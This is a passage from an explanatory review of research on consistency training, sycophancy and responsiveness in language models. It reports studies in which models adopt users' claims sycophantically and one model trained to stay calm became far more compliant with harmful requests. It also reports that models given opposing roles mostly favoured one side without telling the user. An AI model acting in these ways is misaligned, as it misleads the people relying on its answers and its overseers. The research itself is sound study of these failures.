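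Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found the same connection in much stronger models. They added a claim about the answer to each question and attributed it either to the user or to a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the claims corrected a wrong answer and half contradicted a right one. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's claims and 27% of the credible source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore looks far less sycophantic, but it was also far less likely to accept claims from a credible source.

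If a model should change its answer in response to a credible source but not a bare assertion, these figures give a d′ of 0.19 for Opus 5 and 1.28 for Sonnet 5. By this measure, Opus 5, the more stubborn model, was also much worse at telling good support from poor. The comparison is rough, because many of the user's claims were correct and Opus 5 may have had better reason to trust its own answers.

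When Shapira and colleagues told models to resist sycophancy, in instructions that mentioned only the user, the models also became less willing to accept claims from credible sources. The two effects were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four commercial models tested. Confidence can't explain this result, since each comparison was between different instructions to the same model.

Setting to zero the 1,000 weights that most supported sycophantic answers, about one in ten million, made two small open models less sycophantic and barely changed their general abilities. The models also accepted fewer valid corrections from credible sources, but they learned arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from examples as well as before. Models may learn such labels through a largely separate mechanism, so developers may be able to make a model more resistant to users' claims without making it worse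 at following their demonstrations.

Other results suggest that the trade-off depends on how the model reaches its answer. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy almost to zero without making the models less responsive to real evidence. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic was less effective and sometimes backfired. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the measured balance between giving in and correcting a mistake changes with how much a model may write before it answers. A trade-off found with very short replies may therefore shrink when the model can reason at more length.

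### Consistency training that spreads too far

Anti-sycophancy training resembles consistency training but doesn't always use matched pairs. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* uses them, and reports a case where training also suppressed behaviour that users would want. The researchers wanted to stop a model from adopting a persona after reading a list of biographical facts, an effect Berczi and colleagues had found with facts about Hitler. They paired questions preceded by such facts with the answers the model gave when the facts were absent. The training facts were all about Hitler, and the tests covered 44 personas, including harmless cultural figures.

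Two methods stopped the model from adopting any persona. One matched the model's answers between the two prompts, and the model could still respond well to facts about harmless people. The other matched its neuron activity between the prompts. Gautam, Shah and colleagues report that this model no longer responded constructively to biographical facts, even about harmless people.

A likely reason is that the method was too restrictive. A model can't use a biography for anything if its internal state has to be the same with and without it. Matching answers requires only the right response to each training question and leaves the internal state free. But matching internal states doesn't always do this damage. A variant that matched attention patterns left the model's responses to harmless figures intact, though it gave only partial protection against harmful ones.

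Consistent behaviour can also spread to situations where it is wrong. In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its work. Its average frustration, scored by an AI judge from 0 to 10, fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but its compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose from 49% to 87%. They explain that calm engagement is the right response to rejection but not to a dangerous request. Nothing was wrong with the training pairs, so the harm came from overgeneralisation alone, although the result comes from a single model.

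### Training invariance only where it belongs

The obvious remedy is to train invariance on some edits and test responsiveness on others. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, did this for details about a user's race or gender. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in such a detail and sorted them into three groups, following a policy developed with experts:

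- **Invariant:** the answer should stay the same, as with advice on reaching a savings goal.
- **Dependent:** a correct answer has to use the detail. Advice about routine cancer screening, for example, differs between men and women.
- **Agnostic:** either approach is acceptable, as with ideas for a gift.

Their training uses a reward model, a program that scores the quality of responses. It can't simply compare the scores of the two answers in a pair, because the reward model may score the same text differently when the prompt mentions a different group. The most successful method therefore scores both answers under the same prompt. Suppose one prompt mentions a woman and the other a man. The method takes the answers written for the man, changes words such as "he" to "she", and scores them as answers to the woman's prompt. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and τ(y′) is a rewritten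 answer from the other prompt, the gap is

gap = average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′))

Training reduces the square of this gap and of the matching gap under the other prompt. The two answers may differ in wording as long as they are equally good.

In the most relevant experiment, the developers trained a model with 4 billion weights, applying invariance pressure only to invariant pairs and using an ordinary reward for quality on dependent pairs. The model gave more consistent advice where the detail was irrelevant. Where the detail was relevant, the model used it about as much as one trained without invariance pressure, and AI judges rated its answers higher. It also did better on agnostic pairs, whether the judges looked for consistency or adaptation.

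On a multiple-choice test, the model still answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer required treating two groups differently. A simpler method, which averages each answer's score over the two prompts, didn't have this problem, but it lost accuracy on questions that required equal treatment. In a test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, the gap between groups grew as much with either method as with ordinary training.

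Demir and colleagues call their labels contestable claims about when a personal detail should matter. The AI judges also agreed only moderately after correction for chance. The experiment shows that a model can largely learn where someone has drawn the line, but it can't show that the developers drew it in the right place.

The best evidence on example order comes from Sorensen and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning tends to make models less steerable. This is only indirect evidence for the trade-off, because that training did not aim at invariance. They suggest that instruction tuning may give models priors too strong for examples to override, or may focus too heavily on tasks with a single right answer.

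Their own method, Spectrum Tuning, is more informative. Each training prompt contains a set of examples from one source, such as one person's answers to a survey, in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the ones before it, so training rewards it for using the content of the examples but not their order. On new tasks, the trained models were as accurate as the original base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2. When predicting individuals' answers to a survey of values, for instance, Qwen3-14B was right 44.3% of the time after Spectrum Tuning, 41.1% before it and 40.6% after ordinary instruction tuning.

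This training mostly didn't reduce steerability, which suggests that a model can ignore the order of examples and still learn from them. But shuffling examples in training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore their order, as the comparison with PEARL showed. The method also assumes that the source of the examples stays the same throughout the prompt, so the model gets no practice with a user who changes the rule halfway. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model that ignores order would notice a correction.

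To close that gap, a developer could train the model on a mix of shuffled spreadsheets, where the answer should stay the same, and corrections, where moving the last example should change the answer. The model would then have to learn to distinguish the two cases from cues in the text, so training cannot help when the text contains no such cues.

### Asking the user, or stating the assumption

When it is unclear from the text what a user wants, an assistant can ask. Suppose a wrong reading would waste ten minutes of the user's time and answering a question would take one. Asking then saves time on average if the assistant's best guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. For a single restaurant review, the stakes are lower, and it might be better to answer and add a sentence such as "I followed your last example, which differs from the others." The user can read this in a few seconds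 and easily correct a mistake.

Models seldom volunteer that their roles conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal authority, such as representing both a buyer and a seller, and no rule for choosing between them. The models recognised a conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether the roles were compatible. When they carried out a task, they stated the conflict in only 22% of responses, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in 42%.

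In 45% of the responses, the model followed one role and ignored the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but an AI judge found that about a third of these still leaned to one side. When the roles were buyer and seller, 48% of all responses favoured the buyer and 14% favoured the seller. A user relying on the advice would therefore usually have received one side's view without knowing it.

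One odd example among four is a less obvious conflict than two opposing roles, so models may be even less likely to mention it. However, Lee and colleagues didn't test the strongest assistants, and a short instruction to point out conflicts might change the figures a good deal.

Consistency training could make disclosure even rarer. Imran and colleagues found that answer matching made models mention a cue much less often, and it might also teach a model to stop telling the user which reading it chose. Rate matching seems less likely to have this effect.

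A classifier that can output only a label cannot add a comment, but a developer can give it a third option, such as "unclear", and have a person check those cases. This option needs the same two tests as any other answer, because a model that replies "unclear" only when the examples are in a certain order is still inconsistent, and one that replies "unclear" to every unusual example is unresponsive to the user.
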